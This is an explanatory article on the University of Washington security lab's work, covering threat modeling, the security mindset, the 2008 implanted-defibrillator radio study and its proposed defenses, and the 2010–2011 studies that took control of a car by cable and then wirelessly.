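# From car and medical-device hacking to adversarial machine learning at the University of Washington

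## What is the Washington lab, and what does it mean by a threat model?

The Security and Privacy Research Lab is a computer-security group at the University of Washington in Seattle, where it belongs to the Paul G. Allen School, the university's computer science department. It specializes in looking for flaws in new kinds of technology before criminals take an interest in them, often by buying a product and attacking it. With partners at other institutions, members of the lab reprogrammed an implantable heart defibrillator by radio (2008), took over a car from inside (2010) and then from a distance (2011), and used stickers to make image-recognition software misread a stop sign (2017–2018). The stop-sign work brought a group used to attacking physical devices into AI research, specifically adversarial machine learning, which studies how machine-learning systems fail when someone is trying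 to make them fail.

Tadayoshi (Yoshi) Kohno founded the lab. He came to the University of Washington in 2006, after a doctorate at the University of California San Diego and two short spells as a security consultant, according to Georgetown University's *Trailblazing Computer Scientist and Educator Yoshi Kohno Joins Georgetown*. In 2015 he told the National Science Foundation (NSF), for its profile *Benefits and risks of the 'Internet of Things'*, that the lab likes to look in "the places that no one else is looking yet" and moves on once other people start looking there.

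Kohno explained the aim behind this rule in his slides for a talk, *Experimental Computer Security Research*. It is to anticipate the risks of future technologies, deal with them early and inform policy, so that people get the benefits with as little of the danger as possible. He also gave a checklist for choosing a technology to study. It should be very important and changing fast, with potentially serious security risks that neither security researchers nor the technology's own engineers are working on yet. Ideally it is still young, so that the fixes can come before the harm. The researchers then either analyze one product in depth, which suits a new and difficult technology, or compare several, which suits a new method of attack.

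Kohno lists attacks as one of four kinds of security research, along with building systems, studying how people deal with security, and measuring what is already in use. In his view, an attack gives a first idea of what "secure" ought to mean for something nobody has tried to secure: who would attack it, what there is to protect, which attacks might work, and how much they matter.

Kohno left for Georgetown University in August 2025 but still collaborates with Washington students, according to the lab's 2026 news posts. The lab's co-directors are now Franziska Roesner and David Kohlbrenner. Roesner joined the car project as a first-year graduate student and by 2015 was running the lab with Kohno. Kohlbrenner works on hardware and software security. The UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's *People* page lists thirteen doctoral students. The page also lists two former members who worked on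 the stop-sign study. Earlence Fernandes is now a professor in San Diego, and Ivan Evtimov went on to Facebook's AI red team, which attacks the company's own models to find their weaknesses.

### Threat model, attack surface, adversarial example

A threat model is a statement of who might attack a system, what they want, what they know and what they can do. Someone who locks a bicycle outside a station with a cheap cable lock has a threat model, probably an unwritten one, in which the attacker is a passing thief who has no tools and will take whichever bicycle is easiest to steal. The lock is good enough for that thief but won't stop one with bolt cutters. The University of Washington's course slides for autumn 2024 give students a list of questions for building a threat model. What are we trying to protect, and what is it worth? Who might attack, and why? Where might the system be weak,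 and what could an attacker do with the weakness? How likely is that, and what defenses are there?

The attack surface is every channel through which an outsider can get input into a system. For a house, this includes the doors, the windows, the cat flap and the person who answers the bell. Designers tend to forget some of these channels. In the 2011 car study, one way in was the CD player, according to a post republished in the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's news.

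An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The alteration is usually called a perturbation. For example, someone could make small changes to a picture of a dog so that a phone's photo-sorting software files it under "ostrich". Kohlbrenner (2025) uses this pair of animals to introduce the subject in *CSE 484/M584*, a lecture for the lab's undergraduate course.

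### A threat model for a door lock

Some door locks now have a deadbolt that a phone or the manufacturer's servers can open. Ho, Leung and colleagues (2016) examined five commercial models in *Smart Locks*. A threat model for such a lock might begin with a burglar who has never met the household.

- **Attacker:** a stranger with some technical skill and a laptop.
- **Goal:** to get in while the house is empty, without noise or broken glass.
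- **Knowledge:** the make of the lock, and whatever one can learn by buying the same lock and taking it apart. The burglar does not know the owner's password.
- **Access:** a few minutes within radio range of the door. The burglar has no account on the system and cannot get hold of the owner's phone.

The lock's requirements follow from these four lines. The burglar can record the radio messages between phone and lock and replay them later, so the lock has to reject any message it has received before. The burglar can try one code after another, so the lock has to limit attempts. Anybody can buy the lock and study it, so its safety cannot depend on keeping the design secret. The owner should also ask how likely the attack is. Breaking a window with a brick is easier than a radio attack, and most burglars would do that instead. But a radio attack becomes more likely if a single flaw opens every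 lock of the same make, because one skilled person can then sell the method to many unskilled ones.

The attacker could also be a former lodger instead of a burglar. The owner has cancelled the lodger's digital key, but the app is still on the lodger's phone. If the lock can receive the cancellation only through the phone of the person at the door, the lodger may be able to get in by keeping the phone offline. Good encryption does not prevent this. *Threat Modeling Intimate Partner Violence* considers a smart lock in a home where the attacker is an abusive partner. The abuser may live in the house and may have set up the lock, and could log in as an authorized user to try to control the other partner's movements.

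So nobody can say whether the lock is secure until somebody has filled in the four lines. The University of Washington's opening lecture for the course in 2025 makes the more general point that working out what security means is often the hardest part of building a secure system, and that, since perfect security does not exist, the work is managing risk.

Kohno and Johnson (2011), in *Science Fiction Prototyping and Security Education*, point out two limits of threat modeling. It helps only people who suspect they need it, and it can miss what a defense would mean to the people who have to live with it. Their example is a proposal to tattoo passwords on patients with wireless implants, so that a doctor could always find them in an emergency. The idea may look excellent in a threat model, but it may also remind some patients of the concentration camps. To bring out such concerns, Kohno and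 Johnson had students outline science fiction stories about new technologies.

### The security mindset

A teacher of threat modeling has to get students to think of doing it in the first place. Kohno called this habit the *security mindset*, which means asking how a thing can be made to fail or be misused, as well as how it works. He was using the phrase by winter 2007, when it appeared in *Security Reviews* (2007), the instructions for one of his University of Washington courses. Each student group had to review three real or proposed products, one every three weeks, and normally chose products that had no security review online. The review had to state what the product's security goals should be and how it might fall short of them. Students could speculate, and finding an actual flaw was welcome but not required.

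That November Kohno explained the idea to undergraduates in a blog post, *How to think like a security professional* (2007), using an advertisement for an invented product called the Miracle Foo. One reader thinks the product looks cool and wants one. Another wonders how somebody could subvert it, and may already have a way in mind. Kohno wrote that the second reaction does not come naturally to most people but stays useful, while some of the technical material in his courses would be out of date in ten years. It also matters because an engineer who never suspects a problem will not ask anyone for help with it.

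The undergraduate course is CSE 484, which the lab still teaches. In early 2008 its students were posting security reviews of everyday things on a blog, which caught the attention of Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security. His essay *The Security Mindset*, published in *Wired* that March, begins with a toy ant farm that comes with a card instead of ants. The buyer writes an address on the card, and the company mails the ants there. A friend was surprised that ants could come by post, but Schneier found it more interesting that the company would send live ants to anyone he named. He argued that the security mindset involves thinking about how to make things fail, rather than how to make them work, as good engineering does.

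Unwanted ants do little harm, but Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued in Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"* that an interest in apparently harmless failures is itself a mark of the security mindset, because a clever attacker can combine several of them into a serious one. In one case, companies had been sending customers email from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own. Someone registered the domain and received the replies and bounced messages, some of which contained bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq.

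One of the student posts that Schneier picked out was about a car dealership whose service department let the student collect her car after she gave only her last name. The car was in her husband's name, and he had dropped it off. Her *Security Review* (2008) describes how a thief could do the same by overhearing names at the counter in the morning, trying common surnames, or chatting with customers in the shuttle van. She concluded from this small threat model that the dealer had no need to change its policy, because the owner would soon report the theft, the police would look for the license plate, there might be video, and a convicted car thief can face years in prison. Schneier thought one could quibble with the analysis, but what mattered to him was that she had noticed the weakness.

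Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, later borrowed the phrase.

### Can it be taught, and does it belong to security?

Schneier suspected that this mindset is far harder to teach than cryptography or even safecracking, which is why he found Kohno's course worth watching. His doubt was not very firm, since he ends by telling readers that anyone can practice the mindset by taking an attacker's point of view.

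Colin Percival, in *Security is Mathematics* (2008), replied that university mathematics departments had been teaching this mindset for centuries. His evidence was his first analysis course, where the average mark on the first midterm was 29% and three of about forty students scored above half. The exam was all proofs, and a proof that overlooks one case is wrong. Percival argued that security holes also occur in overlooked cases, such as an exceptionally large input, a corrupted file, or a connection that closes at exactly the wrong time. Programmers find and fix the bugs that people encounter every day, so the rare ones remain for attackers to exploit.

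This is convincing for code with a clear specification. It fits the ant farm and the dealership less well, because nobody there had written down a claim to prove. The clerk at the dealership may have followed the procedure perfectly. Pat Cahalan, commenting under Schneier's essay, objected similarly that mathematics teaches rigor but usually deals with closed systems, while real systems are usually open.

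Other readers thought Schneier was flattering his own profession. They said good engineers worry about failure all the time, and one cited Petroski's *To Engineer Is Human*, which had been required reading in his first year. Cahalan answered that engineers mostly study failures with no intelligence behind them, such as a flood or a lightning strike, while security people study failures that somebody causes on purpose. A commenter on Felten's post gave the example of programs that mark the beginning and end of an attachment with a random string of 32 bytes. An engineer can reasonably ignore the chance that the same string also appears inside the attachment, because it is practically nil. But if the program builds the string from the machine's identifier, the time of day and a counter, somebody who knows those three things may be able to predict the string and plant it in a file. The odds of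 a collision may then rise to one in a hundred or higher.

The best argument for treating security as a different problem seems to be that you can't tell how often something will fail when someone wants it to from how rarely it fails by accident. This is a weaker argument that security takes a special kind of mind. Another engineer in the same discussion said he already modeled random faults as if they were deliberate attacks, because that was the best way to do the job.

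None of these writers had data, but Jensen, Berland and Chatterjee (2025) collected some for *Do CS Undergraduates Show Evidence of a Security Mindset without Formal Coursework?* Fifteen computer science undergraduates each spent an hour on a video call, thinking aloud while they worked on the code of a simple text adventure. The game gives players a passcode when they pause so that they can resume later. The students had to design the passcodes and secure the rest of the game. The researchers told them that players would try to cheat, and banned language models because these could have listed the attacks for them. Only two students had taken a security-related course, in both cases cryptography.

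Thirteen students identified threats, and thirteen made at least one design choice for security. Eight carried out an attack themselves. The starter code used level names as passcodes, so one student skipped to a late level by typing its name. Seven found while playing that they could restore their health to any number they liked. The defenses were often weak. Three students disguised the passcode with a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with one a fixed distance along the alphabet, and one of them guessed that it was "completely useless" by cryptographers' standards.

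The results count against the idea that only a few people are born able to think this way. They do not show that a course can instill the habit, since the study made no before-and-after comparison and the researchers deliberately did not grade the quality of the students' reasoning. The fifteen students were also volunteers. A larger problem is that the instructions mentioned an attacker, while Schneier and Kohno cared most about people who notice a problem when nobody has mentioned one. The study is less encouraging about that ability. When the researchers asked the students to put the task in their own words, only six of the fifteen described it as being about security or stopping cheats. One of the other nine, deciding how to store saved games, saw no need for a limit because "no crazy people" would ever start a million of them.

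## What did the 2008 study of an implanted defibrillator find?

An implantable cardioverter defibrillator (ICD) is a battery-powered computer that a surgeon places under the skin just below the collarbone, with wires leading to the heart. It monitors the heartbeat, can pace the heart with small regular pulses, and can give one large shock if the rhythm becomes dangerous. Between 1990 and 2002, surgeons in the United States implanted over 2.6 million ICDs and pacemakers.

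The ICD has a radio so that doctors can communicate with it after the operation without more surgery. They use an external machine called a programmer to download a record of the heart's activity and to adjust when and how the ICD treats the heart. Newer models can also transmit over longer distances, for example to a monitor at home while the patient sleeps.

In *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators* (2008), Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues examined what else someone could do through that radio. Only two of the nine authors, Daniel Halperin and Kohno, were at Washington. Six were at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and the ninth, William Maisel, was a cardiologist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and Harvard Medical School who had hundreds of patients with pacemakers or defibrillators. The senior authors were Kohno, Maisel and Kevin Fu of Amherst. Three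 students, one from Washington and two from Amherst, led the work equally.

The team tested a single ICD, a Medtronic model sold in the US since 2003. They tested it on a laboratory bench, not in a patient. They stored made-up patient details on it, used a signal generator in place of a heart, and attacked it from a few centimeters away.

### Three kinds of attacker

The threat model had three classes of adversary. The first has a commercial programmer, the same machine that a clinic uses. The programmers in the study had no technical way to check that the operator was a doctor. The second adversary only listens, recording communication between an ICD and someone else's programmer. The third can also transmit, using a software radio, a general-purpose radio that can imitate many different devices because a program on an ordinary computer controls its behavior.

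The paper's table of results lists nine possible goals for an attacker. Six involve learning private information: whether a patient has an ICD, its model and serial number, live readings from the heart, and the patient's medical history and identity. All three adversaries could learn all of this. The other three goals involve controlling the ICD by changing its settings, changing or disabling its therapies, or commanding a shock. An adversary with a commercial programmer or a transmitting radio could do all three, but one who only listened could do none of them, because they require sending signals to the ICD.

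Of the three columns in the table, the one for the software radio contains the new and most surprising result. The radio let an attacker request the patient's history without owning any medical equipment. The commercial programmer did what its maker sold it to do, but for someone who should not have been using it. The listener has to wait for a patient's clinic visit, because the ICD sends the history only when a programmer requests it.

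### What was wrong with the device

The ICD and its programmer did not encrypt what they sent each other. In the radio signal, the researchers found readable text giving their fictional patient's name, date of birth, medical ID number and history, and the treating doctor's name and phone number. The heart readings were also unencrypted. When the team fed the ICD an artificial heartbeat and changed its rhythm, the rhythm of the transmitted data changed to match.

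The ICD also lacked authentication, so it could not check who was sending it commands. The researchers did not need to work out its whole radio protocol. They recorded a real programmer sending a command and later played the recording back. This let them change the stored patient name, reset the clock and switch off the therapies, after which the ICD would not have responded to a dangerous heart rhythm. The method was crude because their radio did not listen for the ICD's replies, so they generally repeated a recording for several minutes and then checked whether it had worked.

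The commanded shock involved a different mistake, which was to put a safeguard in the external programmer instead of the ICD. Doctors commonly test a newly implanted ICD by having it deliver a small shock that sets off ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous heart rhythm, to see whether the device detects and stops it. The programmer's software makes it hard to do this by accident while the therapies are off, but an attacker using a different radio could bypass that safeguard. At least three of thirty replays produced the shock, even with all automatic therapies switched off. It averaged 137.7 volts across a test resistor, against 138.4 volts when the commercial programmer gave the command. Halperin and colleagues concluded that an implant should not rely on any external device for its safety checks. If a test exists only to show that the therapies work, the ICD itself should not run it while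 they are off.

The evidence for an attack on the battery is weaker. An ICD's battery is not rechargeable, and replacing it takes surgery. The tested ICD kept transmitting as long as a strong magnet was nearby, and certain radio commands made it transmit for several seconds without a magnet. The researchers inferred that an attacker could drain the battery early by repeating those commands, but they did not measure how much power the transmissions used.

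### How much can one device at short range show?

Rostami, Burleson and colleagues wrote in *Balancing Security and Utility in Medical Devices?* (2013) that in many cases the secrecy of the design was the main barrier to unauthorized access. The 2008 study had shown that outsiders with an oscilloscope and a software radio could get past such a barrier on a defibrillator model already implanted in patients.

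The study could not show how many other devices had the same flaws, because the team tested only one unit of one model from one manufacturer. They also tried each recording only on the ICD it came from, so the study does not show whether a recording from one patient's device would work on another's. If it would not, an attacker would first have to record a session with the victim's own ICD or learn enough of the protocol to write new commands.

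The attack signals crossed a few centimeters of air, without skin or muscle in the way. The lack of tissue probably matters little, since commercial programmers routinely work through the patient's body. The short distance matters more, because an attacker that close to someone's chest has simpler ways of doing harm. However, the team did not try to extend the range. Denning, Fu and Kohno (2008), in *Absence Makes the Heart Grow Fonder*, warned against relying on short range, because other researchers had cheaply built a reader for radio tags that worked from farther away than the tags' designers had expected. Newer implants were also designed to communicate over several meters.

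In a list of questions and answers that Schneier quoted at the time in *Hacking Medical Devices*, the researchers called the risk to patients low and urged patients not to refuse an ICD that a doctor had recommended. They also left out of the paper the details that would have made it a guide for attackers.

Denning and colleagues pointed out that in November 2007 and again in March 2008, vandals put flashing images on epilepsy websites to set off seizures in visitors. These attacks are good evidence that some people will use computers to hurt patients they have never met, but weaker evidence that anyone would attack a defibrillator, because posting an image takes much less skill than attacking an implant by radio and carries less risk of getting caught. Seventeen years after the ICD study, Zhang (2025) wrote in *Using Vibration for Secure Pairing With Implantable Medical Devices* that nobody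 had yet confirmed a real attack on an implant, though many models on the market still had no effective security.

Schneier said the flaws arose because the designers had not thought about security. He may be right, but an experiment on the finished product cannot confirm it. In an emergency, doctors want an ICD that accepts commands from any programmer, so the designers may have left some of that access open deliberately.

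### Three defenses that use no battery power

Adding security to an ICD can create a new way to attack it, because if the device uses its battery to check each request, an attacker can send false requests until the battery is flat. Halperin and colleagues therefore designed defenses powered by the incoming radio signal, as a contactless card is. They built prototypes on an existing research device the size of a postage stamp, with 256 bytes of working memory, and did not put them into a real ICD.

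**Notification** warns the patient. An incoming radio signal powers a small circuit, which sounds a buzzer after a series of requests. The prototype reached 67 decibels at one meter, somewhat louder than conversation. To imitate a chest, the researchers put it in a bag with one centimeter of bacon above it and four centimeters of lean ground beef below. They measured 84 decibels at the surface of the meat and could easily hear the buzzer from a meter away. A patient who is hard of hearing, or in a noisy place, could feel it vibrate instead. However, the prototype drew its power from a commercial tag reader on a much higher frequency than the ICD's. The researchers thought a version for the ICD's own frequency might be possible but did not build one.

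The buzzer warns the patient even if the attacker uses a genuine programmer, which would pass a password check, but it doesn't block the attack. Denning and colleagues, two of whom had helped write the proposal, later objected that a patient may hear the alarm too late to do anything because the attack has already taken effect. False alarms could also frighten people.

**Authentication** makes the programmer prove it is genuine before the ICD turns on its main radio. Every commercial programmer holds the same master key, M, in protected hardware. Each implant has an identity number, I, and its own key, K = f(M, I), where f is a cryptographic function. The exchange has four steps.

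1. The programmer asks for access.
2. The implant replies with I and a random number, N, that it will not use again.
3. The programmer works out K from M and I, encrypts N with it, and sends back the result.
4. The implant does the same encryption and compares the two results. If they match, it allows communication.

Neither key goes over the air. A recording of an old session is useless because the next session will have a different N. The main engineering doubt was whether the encryption and the comparison could run on harvested power alone, and the prototype ran both reliably. But it used a fixed N that the programmer knew beforehand, so the researchers did not test changing N each session, which is the step that prevents replays.

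The master key is the larger weakness. It would have to be stored in machines in hospitals, clinics and ambulances everywhere, and anyone who extracted it from one machine could communicate with every implant. The simple version of the scheme also has no way to cancel a stolen key. The researchers acknowledged this and left key management as an open problem, but noted that their scheme would still be no less secure than a device that accepts commands from anyone.

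**Key exchange that the patient can sense** works without the master key. The programmer sends a plain radio signal to power the circuit, and the implant generates a random key and broadcasts it as sound. A microphone against the patient's chest picks up the key, which the two devices can then use to encrypt their radio messages. The patient feels and hears the exchange, and so has a chance to object. The prototype sent a 128-bit key in 0.4 seconds. The sound measured 75 decibels through a human hand, but when the microphone was not touching the skin, it fell below 60 decibels, the lowest level the meter could measure.

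The researchers said their measurements suggested that eavesdropping would be difficult, but they called for further study. In *On Pairing Constrained Wireless Devices Based on Secrecy of Auxiliary Channels*, Halevi and Saxena (2010) showed that eavesdropping on the sounds of this scheme and two others was feasible, and concluded that all three were less secure than people had assumed. Rostami and colleagues added that the sounding element had to sit about a centimeter below the skin, which they thought ruled out deeper implants such as ICDs. The 2008 team had given one centimeter as a standard depth for an ICD, so the two teams disagree about whether the method suits the device it was designed for.

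The idea of letting the patient feel the exchange has lasted better than the original method. Zhang criticized later proposals because they made the process imperceptible, and patients cannot react to an attack they do not notice. In Zhang's design, someone presses a vibrating device to the patient's chest several times. The device and the implant both measure the vibration, which varies slightly each time with grip and hand position, and derive a shared secret from it. In a trial with 24 volunteers wearing a mock implant, the design wrongly rejected one of 192 legitimate attempts and accepted no false ones.

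### The doctor who has no key

A patient with an ICD might arrive unconscious at a hospital abroad and need an operation. The surgeons have to switch the ICD off first because it may shock the patient during surgery. If the ICD accepts commands from any programmer, they can do this at once, but so can a stranger who bought a programmer on eBay, because the signal is the same whoever sends it. Limiting the ICD to a list of approved programmers would block the stranger but might also block the surgeons.

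This conflict between security and emergency access makes an implant harder to protect than a laptop, because an ICD that locks out a doctor could kill the patient. Denning and colleagues found a problem with each of the usual solutions. The hospital could ask the patient's own doctor for permission, but the connection might be down. The ICD could accept only devices that touch the patient, but an attacker might plant equipment by a subway turnstile. The patient could carry the key on a bracelet, but bracelets get lost or broken in accidents.

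They proposed the reverse of the bracelet. The patient wears a small computer, called a Communication Cloaker, and the implant ignores everyone else while the cloaker is present. When emergency staff remove it, the implant accepts any programmer. Engineers call this *failing open*. A doctor can still access the implant if the cloaker is lost, smashed or out of battery.

The cloaker also controls programmers' access to the implant during routine clinic visits. It shares a long-term secret key with the implant and holds a list of approved programmers. Because its battery is easy to replace or recharge, it can run the demanding cryptography needed to verify a programmer's identity. It then either relays messages between the programmer and the implant, which also lets it keep a complete log, or sends the programmer a temporary key.

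The implant has to detect whether the cloaker is present. A cloaker at the bottom of a handbag could block an ambulance crew's access to the implant, and the crew might never find it, so the designers suggested a pulse sensor. The cloaker would count as present only while it detected a pulse. It would also exchange regular signals with the implant. With more frequent signals, the implant would allow access sooner after someone removed the cloaker, but would use more of its battery.

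Because the implant fails open, an attacker can gain access without forging a message. If the attacker blocks the cloaker's signals with radio noise, the implant will treat the cloaker as absent and accept communication from anyone. Denning and colleagues suggested sending the signals at unpredictable times, sounding an alarm, or having the cloaker jam the attacker in return, which they called potentially controversial. They tested the logic only in a software simulation of 14 Java classes, with messages passing between programs instead of radios, and wrote that nobody should deploy cloakers yet. Since the system depends on removing a wristband, Denning, Kohno and Fu (2008) also asked in the slides for their talk what would happen if the patient's wrist were trapped in a car.

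Other researchers developed the idea into a "shield", a device worn near the body that jams unauthorized commands itself. Rostami and colleagues liked that it would protect implants already in patients without modifying them, but warned that jamming can disrupt other radio equipment and break the law. After reviewing these and several other schemes, they judged that none offered a fully satisfactory balance of security and usefulness.

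### What patients thought of the defenses

A cloaker protects only people who wear it, so patients' preferences matter. *Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators* (Denning, Borning and colleagues, 2010) reports on interviews with thirteen patients, nine with pacemakers and four with ICDs, whose average age was 68. Most of the researchers were at the University of Washington, and they recruited the patients at Maisel's hospital in Boston. Each patient saw mock-ups of eight security systems and said which they liked, disliked and would choose. Eleven gave answers that the researchers could classify.

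| Mock-up | Liked | Disliked | Would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical alert bracelet with a password on the back | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Password tattooed as a visible barcode | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Password tattoo visible only under ultraviolet light | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Plain cloaker wristband | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Wristband that also warns of magnets and calls 911 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Wristband with an extra function of the patient's choice | 0 | 4 | 1 |
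| Implant that detects an emergency and opens itself | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Device that medical staff hold against the body | 3 | 0 | 3 |

None of the patients liked the plain cloaker. They complained that a wristband was ugly, needed charging, caught on things and showed other people that something was wrong with them. They much preferred the version that called for help in a cardiac emergency, which suggests that they valued that help more than protection from hackers. Consistent with this, ten of twelve said they were not concerned that someone might change their implant's settings without permission, though seven of nine agreed that future devices should have protection.

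The researchers had included the tattoos because colleagues at security conferences kept suggesting them. One Jewish patient associated the tattoos with concentration camps, a connection Kohno and Johnson later wrote about. Other patients objected to the implant that opened itself because it would change its state without their knowledge.

The study included only eleven people from one clinic, and some of them were reacting to the look of a particular mock-up, so it cannot establish what most patients want. It better supports the narrower point that a technically sound defense can fail because patients won't wear it. No single system pleased everyone, so the researchers looked for a combination. Offering the device held against the body, the wristband that calls 911 and the ultraviolet tattoo would have given nine of the eleven something they liked. But emergency staff would then have to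 work out which system an unconscious patient had and find the right equipment for it, which is the problem the cloaker was meant to solve.

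## How did researchers take control of a car, first by cable and then by phone?

The Washington lab next attacked a 2009 sedan. The defibrillator was one small computer with one radio, but the car had almost thirty computers, which ran its engine, brakes, lights, locks and radio. In two studies with the University of California San Diego, the lab took control of the car, first through a cable under the dashboard and then remotely.

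The two universities were close to equal partners. Karl Koscher, a Washington doctoral student, was the first author of *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010). Five of its eleven authors were at Washington and six were at San Diego, where the team was led by Stefan Savage, who had studied at Washington. The sequel, *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (2011), by Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues, had six authors from San Diego, including the first author, and four from Washington. Koscher used both studies as chapters of a doctoral dissertation, *Securing Embedded Systems* (2014), and called the work "a huge undertaking" that needed a large team.

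Other groups had already described how an attacker might abuse a car's internal network, and some had sent false messages to single components in a laboratory. The researchers went further by attacking a complete car.

### A network where no message names its sender

An electronic control unit (ECU) is a small computer that runs one part of a car. The simplest have a few kilobytes of memory, according to Koscher, while the most complex are full computers with their own operating systems. Carmakers connect them because many features depend on more than one part of the car. For example, the seat belts can tighten when another unit predicts a crash, and the radio can get louder as the car speeds up.

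The units usually communicate over a CAN bus (short for Controller Area Network), a set of shared wires. Each unit broadcasts short messages to all the others. A message begins with a number that indicates its type, and each unit acts on the types it needs. Nothing in the message identifies the sender or proves that the sender was allowed to send it.

This causes no trouble as long as every unit works as intended. But an attacker who gains control of the radio can use it to broadcast messages that the brake controller acts on, since the brake controller has no way to identify the sender. One compromised unit can therefore control the rest. It can also keep them off the network by continuously sending top-priority messages, because when two units broadcast at once, the message with the higher priority goes first.

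Most cars have several of these networks, and a few units connect to more than one. In 2010 the researchers thought that engineers had separated the networks for security, with the engine and brakes on one side and less important parts on the other. They crossed between them by reprogramming a unit connected to both. Checkoway and colleagues later corrected the 2010 explanation after people in the industry told them that the usual reasons were bandwidth and easier assembly of the system, so the separation may never have been a security barrier.

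### From the workbench to the runway

The team bought two 2009 cars of the same make and model, which they did not disclose. They removed control units from the car to study them individually on a bench, and ran the whole car on jack stands with its wheels spinning in the air. They did the road tests on a decommissioned airport runway, with permission from the City of Blaine in Washington State.

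The researchers got in through the diagnostic port, a socket under the dashboard that US rules require and that mechanics use to find faults. They plugged in a laptop running CarShark, a program they had written that recorded messages on the car's network and could add others. To find out what the messages did, they watched normal traffic and sent large numbers of random messages, a method called fuzzing. Some results were unexpected. Popular Science's *Proof-of-Concept CarShark Software Hacks Car Computers, Shutting Down Brakes, Engines, and More* (2010) reported that the trunk and hood popped open.

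The most serious results involved the **brakes**. On the runway, with the car moving at about 65 kilometers per hour, the researchers disabled them, and pressing the pedal hard made no difference. They could also lock the brakes instantly or brake one wheel without the others.

The researchers stopped the **engine** at the same speed. With the car on jack stands, its engine control unit accepted commands that the carmaker's own standard required it to refuse while the car was moving.

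The researchers could also make the speedometer show a false speed, put any text they liked on the dashboard, and turn off all the lights, inside and out. A driver who suspects a fault will probably look at the instruments first, so an attacker who controls them can hide other attacks or make the driver react to a problem that isn't there.

One demonstration combined several of these. It showed a sixty-second countdown on the dashboard with a clicking noise, honked the horn in the last few seconds, then shut off the engine and locked the doors. This took fewer than 200 lines of code, most of them for keeping time. In another demonstration, the researchers placed a program in the telematics unit, the computer that connects the car to the mobile phone network. The program would erase all trace of itself after a crash, so an investigator might find nothing wrong with the car.

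### A key that lasts a week

The car had some protection. Before accepting new software or certain diagnostic commands, a unit was supposed to run a challenge-and-response check like the one the defibrillator researchers had proposed. But the car's check used keys that were only 16 bits long.

A 16-bit key has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible values. The standard required a unit to allow one attempt every ten seconds, so an attacker who tries them all needs

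65,536 × 10 seconds = 655,360 seconds ≈ 7.6 days.

That is the longest the search can take. On average, the attacker finds the right key in half that time, a little under four days. The attacker can also try keys on several units at once, so about a week is enough for the whole car. Somebody crouching under the dashboard with a laptop couldn't practically wait that long, but a small device left in the port or a program already running on the car's radio easily could.

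The limit of one attempt every ten seconds would have been a good defense if the key had been longer. Each extra bit doubles the time needed to try every key, so finding a 32-bit key at the same rate would take up to 1,360 years. Some units did not enforce the check at all. The telematics unit went through the challenge and response, then accepted new software regardless of the answer.

### "I could cut the brake lines"

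In 2010, the researchers assumed that an attacker could already send messages on the car's internal network. Their paper did not show how anyone could gain that access without a cable, and critics focused on this gap.

alphadogg (2010), in *Hacking Automotive Systems*, posted news of the study on the technology forum Slashdot. One of the first replies was that anybody who climbed under a parked car could cut the brake lines, computer or no computer. Other readers pointed out some differences. A driver with a cut brake line would probably notice before leaving the parking space, while software could wait until the car was approaching a red light. Security staff who inspect an official's car would find a cut line or a bomb, but not a few altered instructions in a control unit. These are good reasons for a president's bodyguards to worry. They matter less to most drivers, who have no enemies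 that patient.

In a 2010 UC San Diego Jacobs School of Engineering press release, *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile*, the researchers advised owners not to be "overly concerned", because the attacks took considerable skill and they knew of nobody who was targeting cars. They meant their paper as a "wake-up call" about future cars, which would have more computers and more wireless connections.

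Several readers in the Slashdot thread objected to the remedy because they repaired or modified their own cars and wanted the diagnostic port to stay open. One, a mechanic, expected carmakers to use security as an excuse to keep independent garages out and protect their own revenue. Kohno accepted that the conflict, which resembled the one over the defibrillator, was real. In Communications of the ACM's *Hacking Cars*, he said manufacturers could limit what a person could do through the port, but that the challenge was to preserve its benefits while reducing the risks.

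Another reader asked whether someone could do all this through OnStar, General Motors' telematics service. Someone replied, suggesting the stereo's Bluetooth connection, but conceded that the idea was "WILDLY far fetched". The team had already taken over a car wirelessly and operated it over the internet. They said so that same month in *New Scientist*'s report *Modern cars vulnerable to malicious hacks*, but would not give details. The 2011 study was the first to give critics the evidence, but it was not simply a response to them.

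### Ways in without a cable

Checkoway and colleagues began by calling the criticism of their earlier work "justifiable". They then distinguished an attacker's *technical capabilities*, which are what the attacker knows and can build, from the *operational capabilities* needed to deliver the attack to a victim's car. They assumed an attacker who had no inside information but could buy a car of the same model, take it apart and study it. Because the brake-line objection was about delivery, they sorted the car's attack surface by how close the attacker had to get.

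- **Indirect physical access:** the attacker never touches the car, but gets somebody else to connect or insert something, such as a mechanic's tool or a CD.
- **Short-range wireless access:** the attacker has a transmitter somewhere between 5 and 300 meters from the car, depending on the channel.
- **Long-range wireless access:** the attacker can be more than a kilometer away, and with a mobile phone connection can be almost anywhere.

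They closely examined one or two channels in each class, and every attack they built gave full control of the car. The table below is based on the one in their paper, with the 2010 cable attack in the first row for comparison. *Scale* is roughly how many cars the attack could reach, and *cost* is the effort of developing it. The researchers judged both rather than measuring them.

| Access | Channel | Kind of flaw | Scale | Cost |
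|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct physical | Diagnostic port | Network accepts commands from any device | Small | Low |
| Indirect physical | CD with new software | Forgotten update feature | Small | Medium |
| Indirect physical | CD with an altered song | Unchecked input length | Medium | Medium to high |
| Indirect physical | Mechanic's tool, used over the workshop network | No authentication | Small | Low |
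| Indirect physical | Mechanic's tool, infected | Unchecked input | Viral | Low |
| Short-range wireless | Bluetooth, through the driver's phone | Unchecked input length | Large | Low to medium |
| Short-range wireless | Bluetooth, through the attacker's device | Guessable PIN and unchecked input length | Small | Low to medium |
| Long-range wireless | Phone call from a laptop | Faulty authentication and unchecked input length | Large | Medium to high |
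| Long-range wireless | Phone call with a recording | Faulty authentication and unchecked input length | Large | Medium to high |

Most of the attacks depended on a *buffer overflow*, which happens when a program copies input into a fixed amount of memory without checking that it fits. If the input is too long, the excess overwrites adjacent memory. An attacker who chooses the excess carefully can make the computer run their own instructions. Programmers had known for many years about this kind of flaw and how to avoid it.

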